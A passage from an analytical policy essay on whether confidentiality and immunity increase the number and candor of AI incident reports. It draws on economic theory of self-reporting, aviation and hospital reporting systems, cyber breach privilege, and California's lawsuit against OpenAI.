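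In the invented example, the authority could charge the company $2.5 million for an incident it reports in confidence. Reporting would then cost $5 million in all, still less than staying silent, and the company would buy the $4 million precaution. The discount would still be large, since a company caught hiding the incident loses $51 million. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts for confessing were often too small. Their argument supports only as much leniency as it takes to get the company to report, and secrecy combined with full immunity may give more than that.

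The theory fits AI incidents imperfectly. Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people might not confess even under such a scheme: the discount may be too small, they may not realize that they broke a rule or how likely they are to be caught, or they may know that detection is unlikely in their own case. The last is a serious problem here. After an incident, a developer can find out whether any outsider noticed and who else holds the logs, so it knows q far better than the agency does. With the extra charge of $2.5 million, developers would go back to hiding incidents with a q between about 0.05 and 0.1. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* analyzes offenders who learn their own chances of being caught before they decide, and finds that the best discount shrinks as those chances vary more, at least when they are spread evenly.

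An AI regulator also controls much less than the authority in the theory, which sets every sanction. Courts, customers and investors determine most of L. But Kaplow and Shavell value confessions mainly for the enforcement costs they save, and mention only in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill can limit the damage. For AI incidents, the warning may be the main benefit, because other developers could fix the same weakness. That would justify a bigger discount than theirs, even if it weakened prevention somewhat.

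### When readers treat silence as bad news

An older argument implies that companies will disclose without secrecy or compulsion. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Without a label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism."

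The argument implies that if the public assumed the worst of any AI developer that published no incident reports, the developer with the mildest record would publish to set itself apart. The developer with the next mildest record would then have to do the same, and so on until only the one with the worst record had not published, and secrecy would gain a company nothing.

The argument is harder to apply to AI incidents because outsiders usually do not know whether one happened, whereas buyers can see the seller's box. Milgrom acknowledged that the result requires a buyer who can detect concealment and in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A developer with a clean record cannot easily prove it, so outsiders cannot distinguish its silence from that of a developer with something to hide. The argument works better once an incident is known, because readers can then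 see what an account leaves out, such as the names of the outside services in OpenAI's.

Readers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory in a laboratory with 324 people. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more for a high guess and the second for an accurate one. In theory, everyone with a 2 or higher should reveal it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent and earned more by doing so, because the guessers guessed too high. Over 45 rounds, players came to behave as the theory predicts only in the version where they learned the true number after every round. General statistics on how often others had disclosed, given late in the session,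 were not enough. The public gets nothing like that round-by-round feedback on AI incidents, since a concealed incident may surface months later or never.

Even a sophisticated reader can struggle to interpret a company's silence when the company has several audiences. In *Silence is Safest* (2018), Bond and colleagues model risk-averse firms that do not know what their audience wants to hear. Some of these firms stay silent because silence makes their outcomes depend less on the audience's preferences. Firms in the model also disclose less when the rules require any disclosure to be entirely public.

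Laboratories have a reason to withhold information that could help their rivals. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory with proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they hold back more findings. Silence may then conceal technical success as well as danger, so outsiders who "assume the worst" no longer have a clear idea of what to assume. An incident report can also reveal how advanced a laboratory is, as the Hugging Face breach did by showing how well OpenAI's models could hack.

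Ding illustrates the effect with invented numbers. With only a public channel, among laboratories that have such evidence, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others issue a warning. Adding a confidential channel to defenders raises the shares that report through either channel to 31% and 33%, and the chance that a public warning provokes the rival falls from 61% to 8%. Rewarding public warnings works less well because it increases their number but also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one, and beyond some point the warnings increase the risk of an accident. These results depend on the rival never learning of a confidential report, which is a strong assumption in an industry with so few companies.

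### Employees and companies fear different things

The model applies to an employee as well as a company, but the losses are different. Wei and Heim find that individuals who do not report mainly fear being identified and then facing reprisals or a damaged reputation. An employee's L is a lost job or career or, in a bad case, prosecution. Hiding the employee's name can bring c close to zero even if everyone reads the rest of the report. A company fears lawsuits and the reactions of competitors and investors. These depend on the report's contents, so hiding the company's name helps it less than a legal privilege or a rule that keeps technical details from rivals.

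Employees and employers can therefore disagree about whether to report an incident. An engineer who owns no shares bears little of the company's $50 million loss and may want to report what the company would rather keep secret. An engineer who caused the incident may hide it from a company that would have reported it, and protecting the company does not protect that engineer. Wei and Heim add that fear also affects internal reporting when the government requires the company to pass on reports with names attached, and that some people stay afraid even when a system is anonymous. An agency could reasonably require a company to identify itself but let it omit its employees' names.

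### Outside detection as a substitute for secrecy

Secrecy brings in reports by lowering c. Raising q can do the same, because a company that expects someone else to expose an incident has less to gain by hiding it. Rearranging the inequality, the largest share of L that a company will accept as the price of reporting is q(1 + F/L). With the invented L of $50 million and F of $1 million:

| Chance that a hidden incident surfaces (q) | Expected cost of silence | Largest share of L the company will accept by reporting |
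|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $1.02 million | 2% |
| 0.1 | $5.1 million | 10% |
| 0.5 | $25.5 million | 51% |
| 0.98 | $50 million | about 100% |

Better detection lets a government require more open reports. It also strengthens a company's motive to prevent incidents, which secrecy weakens. At q = 0.5, a company is still better off reporting than staying silent even if the report costs it half of L, and each incident then costs it $25 million instead of $2.5 million. As before, this holds only if a company that reports fares better than one exposed by someone else.

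Several weaker sources can together produce a q of 0.5. If outsiders who hold copies of the logs had a 30% chance of exposing an incident, victims 20% and whistleblowers 10%, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them would expose it would be about 50%. These figures are also invented, but aviation does have overlapping sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

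An agency can also choose whom to audit. When Kaplow and Shavell extend their theory to harms of different sizes, the authority most often examines people who report no harm. For AI, that would mean most often auditing the developers that report the fewest incidents. Ding proposes mandatory logs of safety evaluations, which an overseer would keep confidential, to reveal which results laboratories choose not to publish.

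Confidential audits have little effect on the decision to report unless fines are large or the findings can be published. Suppose an auditor is certain to discover the incident but may tell only the regulator, which fines the company $1 million without publicity. The chance of public exposure is still 10%, so silence costs $5 million plus the fine. Certain detection therefore raises the cost of silence only from $5.1 million to $6 million. The fine must also clearly apply. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies used the exemption to stay silent even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key.

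Detection also works better for events than for their causes. Outsiders can notice a break-in, but often only the company can investigate what led to it, and fear of liability discourages it from doing so. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It points to signs of this in cyber insurance. More outside detection could worsen the problem by making an inquiry's findings more likely to end up in court. A legal privilege limited to the analysis of causes would address that fear while still requiring the company to disclose the incident.

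## Whether confidentiality brings in more reports

Denmark changed the rules on who could read its aviation safety reports twice within five years, first making the reports more open and then more secret. In the mid-1990s Danish pilots could voluntarily report faults, errors and other events that had not led to an accident to the civil aviation authority. The law did not protect them if a journalist asked for a report or a prosecutor took an interest in it. In 1997 the authority had to release the contents of reports under the freedom of information act. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

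This is unusually direct evidence about public access, because the penalties pilots faced apparently stayed the same while more people could read the reports. But it is a single before-and-after comparison, and Christensen gives the ratio without the underlying numbers. Denmark's accident investigators also stopped passing supplementary information to the authority in response to the release. If the authority had counted any of that information as reports, part of the fall came from the investigators' decision. The pilots who stopped reporting may also have feared prosecution more than embarrassment, since a prosecutor could now read about their mistakes in a newspaper. A law that barred prosecution but left the reports public might have kept many of those pilots reporting.

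### The Danish law of 2001

Denmark's aviation authority opened talks with the transport ministry in 1998, and in 2001 parliament voted unanimously to change the air navigation act. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a Danish paper for an international conference of aviation officials, describes the new system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others had to report, the authorities could no longer disclose the reports, and nobody could be prosecuted on the basis of their own report. In the first two years, reports about flight operations were more than 75% above the old level. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 69% concerned flight operations.

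The 75% increase is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the starting year. If the starting year is 1998, when reports had already halved, flight reports climbed back to only about 88% of their 1996 number (0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875). The law's duty to report, secrecy and immunity would then have done little more than recover reports lost between 1996 and 1998. If the starting year is 2001, and reports had already recovered by then, the law brought in more reports than the old voluntary system had.

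The duty to report, backed by a fine, probably does not explain the Danish increase alone; the law's protection for people who reported likely contributed too. EUROCONTROL's *Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005), by a task force of the body that coordinates European air traffic control, drew on interviews in a dozen countries. It found that where the law did not support people who reported, controllers usually reported only what they could not get away with hiding. A duty without protection therefore seems to bring in mainly events that somebody else would have noticed. But Denmark introduced secrecy and immunity together, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

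*Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, summarizes an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, then head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. Under the rules it describes, people who report within 72 hours are safe from punishment unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. A pilot's report about a controller's mistake does not incriminate the controller, provided that the controller reports it too. Each knows that the other has a duty to report, so staying silent is risky. The Danish system therefore depends on the chance that someone else will report the incident, as well as on secrecy. An AI developer whose incident had no outside witness would be under much less pressure to report it.

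Two papers report Nørbjerg's figures for air traffic control differently. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, gives 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year, which would be a 65-fold increase. Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, written for the Dutch parliament, explains that before the law, controllers reported only losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The 980 covers everything the law told them to report, including radio failures and departures from procedure. Reports of losses of separation alone rose from about 15 a year to 40 to 50, so they roughly tripled.

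Naviair made other changes that could have contributed to the tripling. According to GAIN, it set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists, briefed controllers on the law, let them report from any computer, and told them what came of their reports. Reports went into a locked compartment that only the investigators could open, and investigators could give a name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. Breaking the guarantee of confidentiality was an offence. Although reporting was "non-punitive", a controller might still need retraining or lose a certificate after a report.

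The increase lasted. The authority received 20,722 reports from August 2001 to late March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year, close to the figure for 2002. Over the same period it published anonymized annual reports, which were mostly statistics until 2003 and included much more analysis from 2004, with no visible drop in reporting. This is some evidence from Denmark that an agency can publish what it learns without deterring people from reporting, as long as it withholds the individual reports.

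Report counts are a poor guide to how many events occur. The first Danish reports revealed many cases in which aircraft might have strayed onto runways, and in autumn 2002 the authority ran a campaign about them. Christensen's figures for runway incursions in private aviation are 23 in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The authority took the decline as gradual improvement. But the initial jump could easily mean that the campaign had taught pilots to report, and some of the later decline could mean that they lost interest in reporting. Every count in this section has the same problem, because more reports may reflect more honesty, more hazards or an easier form.

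### A prosecution in the Netherlands

Advocates of protected reporting often cite a Dutch case. On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead and aborted the take-off. The Dutch air traffic control organization, LVNL, investigated and made 23 recommendations. Among other problems, it found that buttons on a new panel in the tower were ambiguous and that an assistant controller had no ground-radar screen. Two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged the assistant, a trainee controller and the trainee's coach with providing air traffic control in a dangerous way. In August 2001 a court fined the trainee and the coach and acquitted the assistant. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

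SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, which gives this history, also says that controllers' incident reports dropped by 50% while the case went on, but cites no source. Moxon, writing in the trade magazine Flight International, had taken the same figure from Eurocontrol, along with a comment from LVNL's head that "we are still suffering because of it." Another Flight International article gives LVNL as the source of the figure.

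LVNL's numbers appear in a small chart in CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, which the trade association of air traffic control providers produced to spread LVNL's methods. It counts reported occurrences that air traffic control had caused:

| Year | Reported occurrences | Events in the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Prosecutor brings charges about two years after the incident |
| 2001 | 36 | First trial, in August |
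| 2002 | 26 | Appeal verdict, in September |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

The largest fall is 42%. LVNL (2024) writes that reports "tumbled" after the convictions of 2002, but the chart shows most of the fall before the appeal verdict, so the timing fits the charges and the first trial better. The chart has no figures for years before 2000, so we can't tell whether 45 was a normal number. The numbers are also small. If reports had arrived independently at an unchanged rate, two years' totals would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, though the calculation slightly overstates the evidence against chance because it compares the highest year with the lowest. Reports may also have fallen because controllers made fewer mistakes once LVNL acted on its 23 recommendations.

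The recovery fits poorly with the usual account, because reports were back at 45 in 2004, two years before Dutch law began to protect people who report. Legal protection cannot have caused the recovery, although the campaign for it or the end of the trials might have reassured controllers. One piece of evidence supports the claim that the prosecution mattered. Flight International quotes a Eurocontrol official, Erik Merckx, whose impression was that there had been no similar fall across Europe at that point, though he gave no count. If controllers elsewhere carried on reporting, a general change in air traffic or in reporting habits is a less likely cause of the Dutch fall.

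Even on the most favorable reading, the case is more about punishment than secrecy. The Delta pilots had seen the other aircraft, so hiding the controllers' names from the public would not have hidden the incident from a prosecutor. A promise of immunity would have helped the controllers. LVNL felt that the prosecutor should have pursued the organization instead of the employees, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024). The same approach would apply directly to AI, where an engineer could be protected from punishment for a report that still counted against the company.

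Since 2014, LVNL has published its serious incidents on its website, with basic facts within five working days and findings once an investigation ends. It does not publish reports on accidents. Another CANSO guide, also titled *Safety Evolution Guide*, reports that controllers accept the practice five years on and that the press pays little attention to incidents LVNL discloses itself. LVNL's *Safety Communication* makes the same claim after almost ten years. Prosecutors use the public register to check that LVNL follows up on its incidents, and LVNL believes this makes them less inclined to pursue cases.

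These are an organization's accounts of its own success, and neither compares the number of reports before and after 2014. LVNL now handles about 2,000 incident reports a year, but that total covers many more kinds of event than the 45 in the chart. Still, LVNL noticed no harm when Dutch controllers lost some secrecy after gaining immunity, whereas in Denmark in 1997, pilots lost secrecy when they had no immunity, and the number of reports fell by half. The contrast suggests that public knowledge of an incident may discourage reports mainly when it can get the person who reported it punished.

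### Reasons for silence that secrecy does not remove

The Eurocontrol task force treated fear of prosecution and fear of public access to names and details as separate legal obstacles to reporting. Freedom of information laws were a major obstacle in only a minority of countries. Among the organizations the task force surveyed, the most important obstacle was a weak safety culture. Staff feared blame from their managers, heard nothing after they reported, or saw nothing change. Some employers suspended controllers after every reported incident, which cut their pay, and keeping the reports from newspapers would not have prevented that.

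In FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol bemoans reluctance of staff to report lapses*, Eurocontrol's safety chiefs argue that nobody dares to use reporting systems that lack legal protection. But the task force found that the share of air traffic control providers that considered their country's incident-data system well established rose from just over 20% in 2002 to 50% in 2004, when many countries still had no protective law. Some participants also thought that younger controllers were less reluctant to report even without formal protection. These are survey answers about systems and attitudes, so they cannot show how many more reports legal protection would have brought in.

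People also have to know about a legal danger before it can deter them. Houtman (2009), who had spent some 20 years in the aviation police before joining LVNL, drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, mostly from people in Dutch aviation and law enforcement, for *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*. One young pilot, asked about an imaginary mid-air collision, planned to tell the police everything and was appalled to learn that this could lead to an arrest for manslaughter. Houtman concludes that a more forceful use of criminal law had made people less willing to report in some fields. The evidence is only what people said about themselves and their colleagues, but it could plausibly explain the Dutch figures. After a famous trial, controllers who had never thought about the law before could stop reporting, and this effect could fade as they forgot the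 trial.

According to GAIN, New Zealand's compulsory system removed identifying details for anyone who asked for confidentiality, but this rarely happened. Most people who report may not care much about secrecy, or those who needed it may never have reported, perhaps because they did not trust the offer. The country's aviation authority leaned towards the second explanation. It thought many people hesitated to report because the law still made carelessness an offence, which again suggests that people feared punishment more than being identified.

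### NASA's system and the railroads' copy

The American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) combines secrecy and immunity in a way that explains much of its appeal. It began after an airliner hit a hill near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same hill some weeks earlier, but the warning had stayed inside that airline. ASRS was meant to carry such warnings across the industry, and it works as follows:

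1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine these people and suspend their licences, does not receive it.
2. NASA's analysts set aside reports of accidents and crimes, which have no protection, and pass them to the authorities. They read the others for hazards and may call the sender with questions.
3. NASA sends back the part of the form that carries the sender's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. The sender then holds the proof of having reported.
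4. The analysts de-identify the report. If a hazard is urgent, they warn the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
5. De-identified reports go into a database that anyone can search.

A report to NASA's system is confidential when it arrives and close to anonymous once NASA sends the name back to the reporter, so NASA has only a short time to ask questions. Hudson points out that fully anonymous reports are open to abuse.

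The immunity goes beyond the ban on using reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported to NASA. According to Hudson, the main conditions are that the person reported within ten days and that the event involved no crime or accident. The violation must also have been inadvertent.

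Because of this waiver, people who report an event are treated more leniently than those who don't if it comes to light some other way. Secrecy alone would not give them that advantage. A pilot who suspects that air traffic control has noticed a mistake gains protection by reporting it, and loses little if nobody noticed. An AI regulator could do something similar by reducing its own penalties for developers that report promptly, but it could not promise that courts or customers would be equally lenient.

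ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976. A newer program for American air traffic controllers collected over 165,000 within about a decade of its national launch in 2010, according to a statement in Flying that praises the program. Protected systems can therefore attract a great many reports, but we can't tell from these totals how many the same people would have filed without protection. Some pilots presumably report to ASRS to protect themselves, since filing takes little effort. Several people may also report the same event, each to get the protection.

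The railroad scheme that Wei and Heim describe, which only 23 of about 800 companies joined, is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Like ASRS, it sends reports to NASA. One difference is that a railroad worker can use C3RS only if their employer has joined, while a pilot can report to ASRS without asking an airline. The employer has to agree because joining means giving up some of its power to discipline workers. The low figure therefore reflects the choices of companies more than those of workers. It also counts a tiny local railroad the same as a national one, so the share of workers with access could be quite different from 3%.

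C3RS suggests that confidentiality alone is not enough to make companies welcome a reporting system. Nearly all railroads declined to join, even though it offered them reports of dangerous events that their own staff might otherwise have hidden, with names kept secret. But C3RS does not show how a railroad would respond to a request to report its own failures, which is closer to what a frontier developer faces.

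### Hospitals

Claims about medical reporting sometimes rely on evidence from aviation. An article in PSQH, a patient-safety magazine, states that reports to confidential systems show "a dramatic drop" when legal proceedings threaten to expose contributors. It cites work that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker published in 2003, the year after the Dutch appeal verdict. The drop may well be the one at Schiphol, and if so, it adds nothing to the evidence above. Dekker also supervised Houtman's thesis. The literature on prosecution and reporting is smaller than the number of citations suggests.

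A Danish law of 2004 made hospital incident reporting compulsory and non-punitive, for near misses as well as harm to patients. Danish researchers have estimated that staff reported only about 4% of incidents. When the consultancy Ramboll evaluated the system in 2006, 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses said one reason they did not report incidents was that they doubted the system could prevent future ones. Others thought the hospital handled reports badly. Hospital staff are also busy and tired, and filling in a form takes time away from patients. Protecting staff from punishment seems to have left most of these obstacles in place. Similarly, an AI incident agency that never tells companies what it did with their reports will probably receive fewer of them, however well it keeps secrets.

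The evidence closest to a company's point of view is a survey of hospital leaders. In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005), Weissman and colleagues surveyed chief executives and chief operating officers in six American states, and 203 hospitals responded. Of the leaders who answered, 69% thought a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents inside the hospital, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. More than 80% wanted the names of both the hospital and the professionals involved kept confidential.

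These are the expectations of leaders who had an interest in the answer, because their hospitals would be the ones in court. The survey did not count reports under either arrangement. In states that already disclosed incidents, 22% of leaders were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% in the others. Experience with disclosure may have made leaders less fearful, or those states may have adopted it because their hospitals objected less in the first place.

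### Little of the evidence concerns companies

The table grades each case as evidence for one claim, that keeping reports secret increases their number.

| Case | What changed | What happened | Who chose | Grade for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997 | The public gained access | Reports halved by 1998 | Mostly individuals | Moderate; one comparison, and investigators also withheld information |
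| Denmark, 2001 | A duty, secrecy and immunity began together | Flight reports rose over 75%; reported losses of separation about tripled | Individuals | Weak for secrecy alone; good for the whole package |
| Netherlands, 2000–2004 | A prosecutor charged controllers | Reports fell 42%, then recovered | Individuals | None; weak evidence for immunity |
| ASRS | No comparison available | More than two million reports | Individuals | Weak |
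| C3RS | Railroads could join a confidential system | 23 of about 800 joined | Companies | Slightly unfavorable |
| Hospital leaders' survey | Nothing; leaders gave opinions | 69% expected openness to discourage internal reports | Leaders, about their staff | Weak |

Almost all the evidence here concerns people who feared for their jobs, licences or liberty, but the Eurocontrol task force found that organizations also had reasons to withhold information. Some countries and air traffic control providers worried about unfavorable comparisons of their safety records, some thought transparency would hurt their public image, and a few feared higher insurance premiums. An AI developer would find all of these worries familiar. The task force thought the concern about image was mistaken, and it did not measure how much information organizations withheld because of any of these worries.

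The lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might have been a better test of whether companies share more when the law protects them. It expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, so companies went six weeks without legal protection they had relied on for almost a decade. Industry groups, which represent the businesses the law protects, had warned that sharing would fall sharply without it.

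Counts of what companies shared with the government in those weeks would be hard to interpret. The federal government shut down the day the law lapsed and reopened the day Congress revived it. The civilian cybersecurity agency, which runs the main federal channel, had sent much of its staff home. Sharing could have fallen because companies feared lawsuits, or because there were fewer officials to exchange information with. If sharing held steady, companies might have expected Congress to restore the protection soon. Even a clear fall would not show whether companies valued secrecy or immunity more, because the act also exempts shared information from public-records requests and limits how regulators may use it.

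Exchanges between companies would make a cleaner test, because the act protects those too and the industry groups that run them stayed open during the shutdown. These groups could compare how many warnings each member contributed before, during and after the lapse. If Congress lets the law expire again, they would have a second chance to make the comparison.

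## Whether confidentiality makes reports more candid

Candor is how fully and truthfully a report describes what failed, who knew and when. A developer can report every incident on time and still lack candor, for example by leaving out a warning that its staff dismissed. Counting reports cannot reveal such omissions.

Researchers can measure candor in several ways. The simplest is to check whether a report covers what it should, such as the date of discovery, the safeguards that failed and any earlier warnings. Another is to check whether the authors admit their own errors, as OpenAI did when it disclosed the advice of June 27 to let its test continue. A stricter check compares the report with records that its authors did not write, such as system logs. An outside investigator can also judge whether the report contains enough information to prevent a similar incident. These measures can give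 different results, since a company might admit a mistake but give other developers no technical detail they could use.

### What pilots put in confidential reports

The most detailed comparison comes from one European airline, whose database held both confidential and ordinary voluntary reports from pilots. In *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, Sieberichs and Kluge analyzed 1,744 reports from 2002 to 2019 in which pilots described incidents caused by their own errors or violations. For each report, a coder recorded the main unsafe act and counted the conditions behind it, such as fatigue, distraction or a misread instrument. The 1,039 confidential reports averaged 1.76 such conditions, compared with 1.22 in the other 705.

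That is a moderate difference, but it does not come from an experiment. Confidential reports more often concerned routine violations, in which breaking a rule has become a habit, and reports of violations contained more background conditions than reports of errors. The larger share of violations explains little of the gap, though. Even if all 282 reports of violations had been confidential, the published averages imply that the other confidential reports would still have contained about 1.67 conditions each. Pilots with more to explain may also have preferred the confidential channel, in which case some of the extra detail would have appeared in an ordinary report if they had filed one.

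The extra detail the study found also concerned only pilots' own state and surroundings. In a trial run with 200 reports, the researchers found the categories for poor supervision and organizational influences unsuitable for this material and dropped them. The study therefore does not show whether confidentiality made pilots franker about their managers, which is closer to what an AI regulator would want to hear from a developer's staff.

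Pilots reported few errors of judgment even though they could do so in confidence. About 75% of the reports described slips in carrying out a procedure or handling the aircraft, and 16% described violations. Fewer than 9% described errors of judgment, and only four of those involved a failure to prioritize tasks. Sieberichs and Kluge cite two surveys suggesting that judgment errors are underreported rather than rare. In one, the largest number of unreported incidents came from poor decisions, such as landing with less fuel than the law required. In the other, pilots said they were unlikely to report incidents caused by their operational decisions.

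Pilots may not recognize a bad decision as an incident if the flight ends safely. The June 27 advice was a similar decision, and it could have looked reasonable until the breach in July. If AI engineers behave like these pilots, a confidential channel would collect many reports of botched procedures but few of bad decisions. Asking on the report form who considered stopping a test, and why they let it continue, might make reports more candid than another promise of secrecy would.

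Other support for the claim is thin. In *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, the PSQH article discussed earlier, Dekker and Laursen write that confidential reports "typically hold greater candor," citing a single paper from 1995.

The anonymity that protected pilots in the airline study also kept the researchers from checking whether the pilots' accounts were true. An independent record existed, because the airline monitored flight data and could order a pilot to write a report after an extreme deviation. But the researchers excluded the 19 reports written on request, and they could not match the others to flights because they had neither names nor dates.

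### Hospital reports and patient records

A patient's chart is a record of what happened that is independent of incident reports. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, reviewers looked for harm in the charts of a sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported it. Staff had reported about 14% of the harmful events. Classen and colleagues (2011) checked 795 patient records from three American hospitals against a list of warning signs. They found 354 harmful events, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

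These audits mostly measure missing reports, which can't show how candid the filed reports were. They do show that fear explains only part of why reports are missing. According to the hospitals, staff had not considered 62% of the harmful events reportable, and another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had missed this time. A nurse who thinks of an infection as a normal complication will leave it out whether the report is confidential or public.

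### The Patient Safety Act

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 so that hospitals could analyze their mistakes without writing evidence for the other side in a lawsuit. It works in three steps:

1. A hospital collects information about an incident, and its own analysis of the causes, inside a system it has set aside for the purpose.
2. It sends the material to a patient safety organization, an outside body that the federal government lists and that studies incidents from many hospitals. This body does not regulate the hospital.
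3. The material becomes "patient safety work product." With narrow exceptions, litigants cannot obtain it, courts cannot admit it as evidence, and citizens cannot get it through a records request. One exception lets a judge release evidence of a crime after examining it in private.

The protection does not cover the patient's chart, the bills or other original records. An injured patient can use these to prove what happened, but cannot read the hospital's internal discussion of why.

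Official reviews offer little evidence on candor. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, concluded that it was too early to judge the Act because few of the patient safety organizations it interviewed had begun to receive data. In 2019 the inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80% of those hospitals thought the feedback had helped prevent further incidents. But hospitals were still unsure how far the legal protection extended, and incompatible report formats had held back the national database meant to pool the lessons. The 2019 review relied on hospitals' opinions and did not compare protected reports with unprotected ones.

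The inspector general repeated the chart audit with patients from October 2018 and found that hospitals had captured about half of the harm, up from 14% in the first audit. The second audit also counted harm that hospitals had found through other kinds of monitoring, not just staff reports, so the increase cannot be attributed to the Act.

The hospitals' uncertainty was reasonable. In 2017 Florida's supreme court held that a hospital could not make incident reports required by state law secret by also placing them in its protected system. The ruling stops hospitals from using the Act to hide records they owe to others, but it also means they have to know in advance which documents the state could claim. An AI developer subject to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules would face the same problem if Congress gave similar protection to the developer's internal analyses.

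### Lawyers in breach investigations

When hackers break into an American company, the company usually relies on two older legal protections to keep its analysis of the causes confidential. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because litigation is expected. To bring a technical investigation under either protection, a company often has its lawyers hire the forensic firm and receive the findings.

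Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied the results through more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often:

- told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defenses;
- restricted direct contact between the investigators and the client;
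- insisted on a forensic firm that did not already know the client's networks;
- kept the findings from most of the client's own staff;
- refused to give insurers, regulators or law enforcement anything in writing.

Law firms also increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. That is the worst result by any of the measures of candor above, because it leaves nothing for anyone to check or learn from.

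The lawyers had a reason for each omission. When investigators offer nine ideas for fixing a client's security, one lawyer in the study tells them "don't put those in the report," according to The Stack, a technology news site. If the client adopts only three and one of the other six would have stopped a later breach, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

Legal privilege gives companies another reason to limit who reads a report. According to *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, judges may treat wide circulation as a sign that a company commissioned the report for business purposes instead of litigation. Sharing a privileged document with an insurer can forfeit the privilege. Courts are also more likely to protect a report if outside lawyers hired the investigators and the work differed from the investigators'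 ordinary services. A company therefore takes a legal risk when it shares the report with an engineer who could fix the weakness, or has it written by an investigator who knows the network well.

Interviews can reveal practices and motives, but not how often each practice occurs or what the same investigators would have written without privilege. Abolishing privilege would not necessarily make reports franker. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers also limit what goes on paper in case their claim of privilege fails, and a company that could not claim privilege would have more reason to do that.

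Whether others can learn from a protected report depends on what a company must do to earn the protection. A company keeps a breach report privileged by limiting who reads it, and strengthens its claim to privilege by writing for litigation instead of repair. A hospital earns protection under the Patient Safety Act by sending its analysis to an outside body whose job is to learn from it. If a new protection for AI developers followed the breach model, a developer could describe the cause of an escape frankly to its lawyers while its own safety team, and every other developer with the same flaw, learned nothing from the report.

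### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI published its long August report on the Hugging Face breach with no guarantee that it would not be used in court. On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53, and the breach had not triggered SB 53's reporting duty. Boone reported that the state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices. According to Smalley, the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation.

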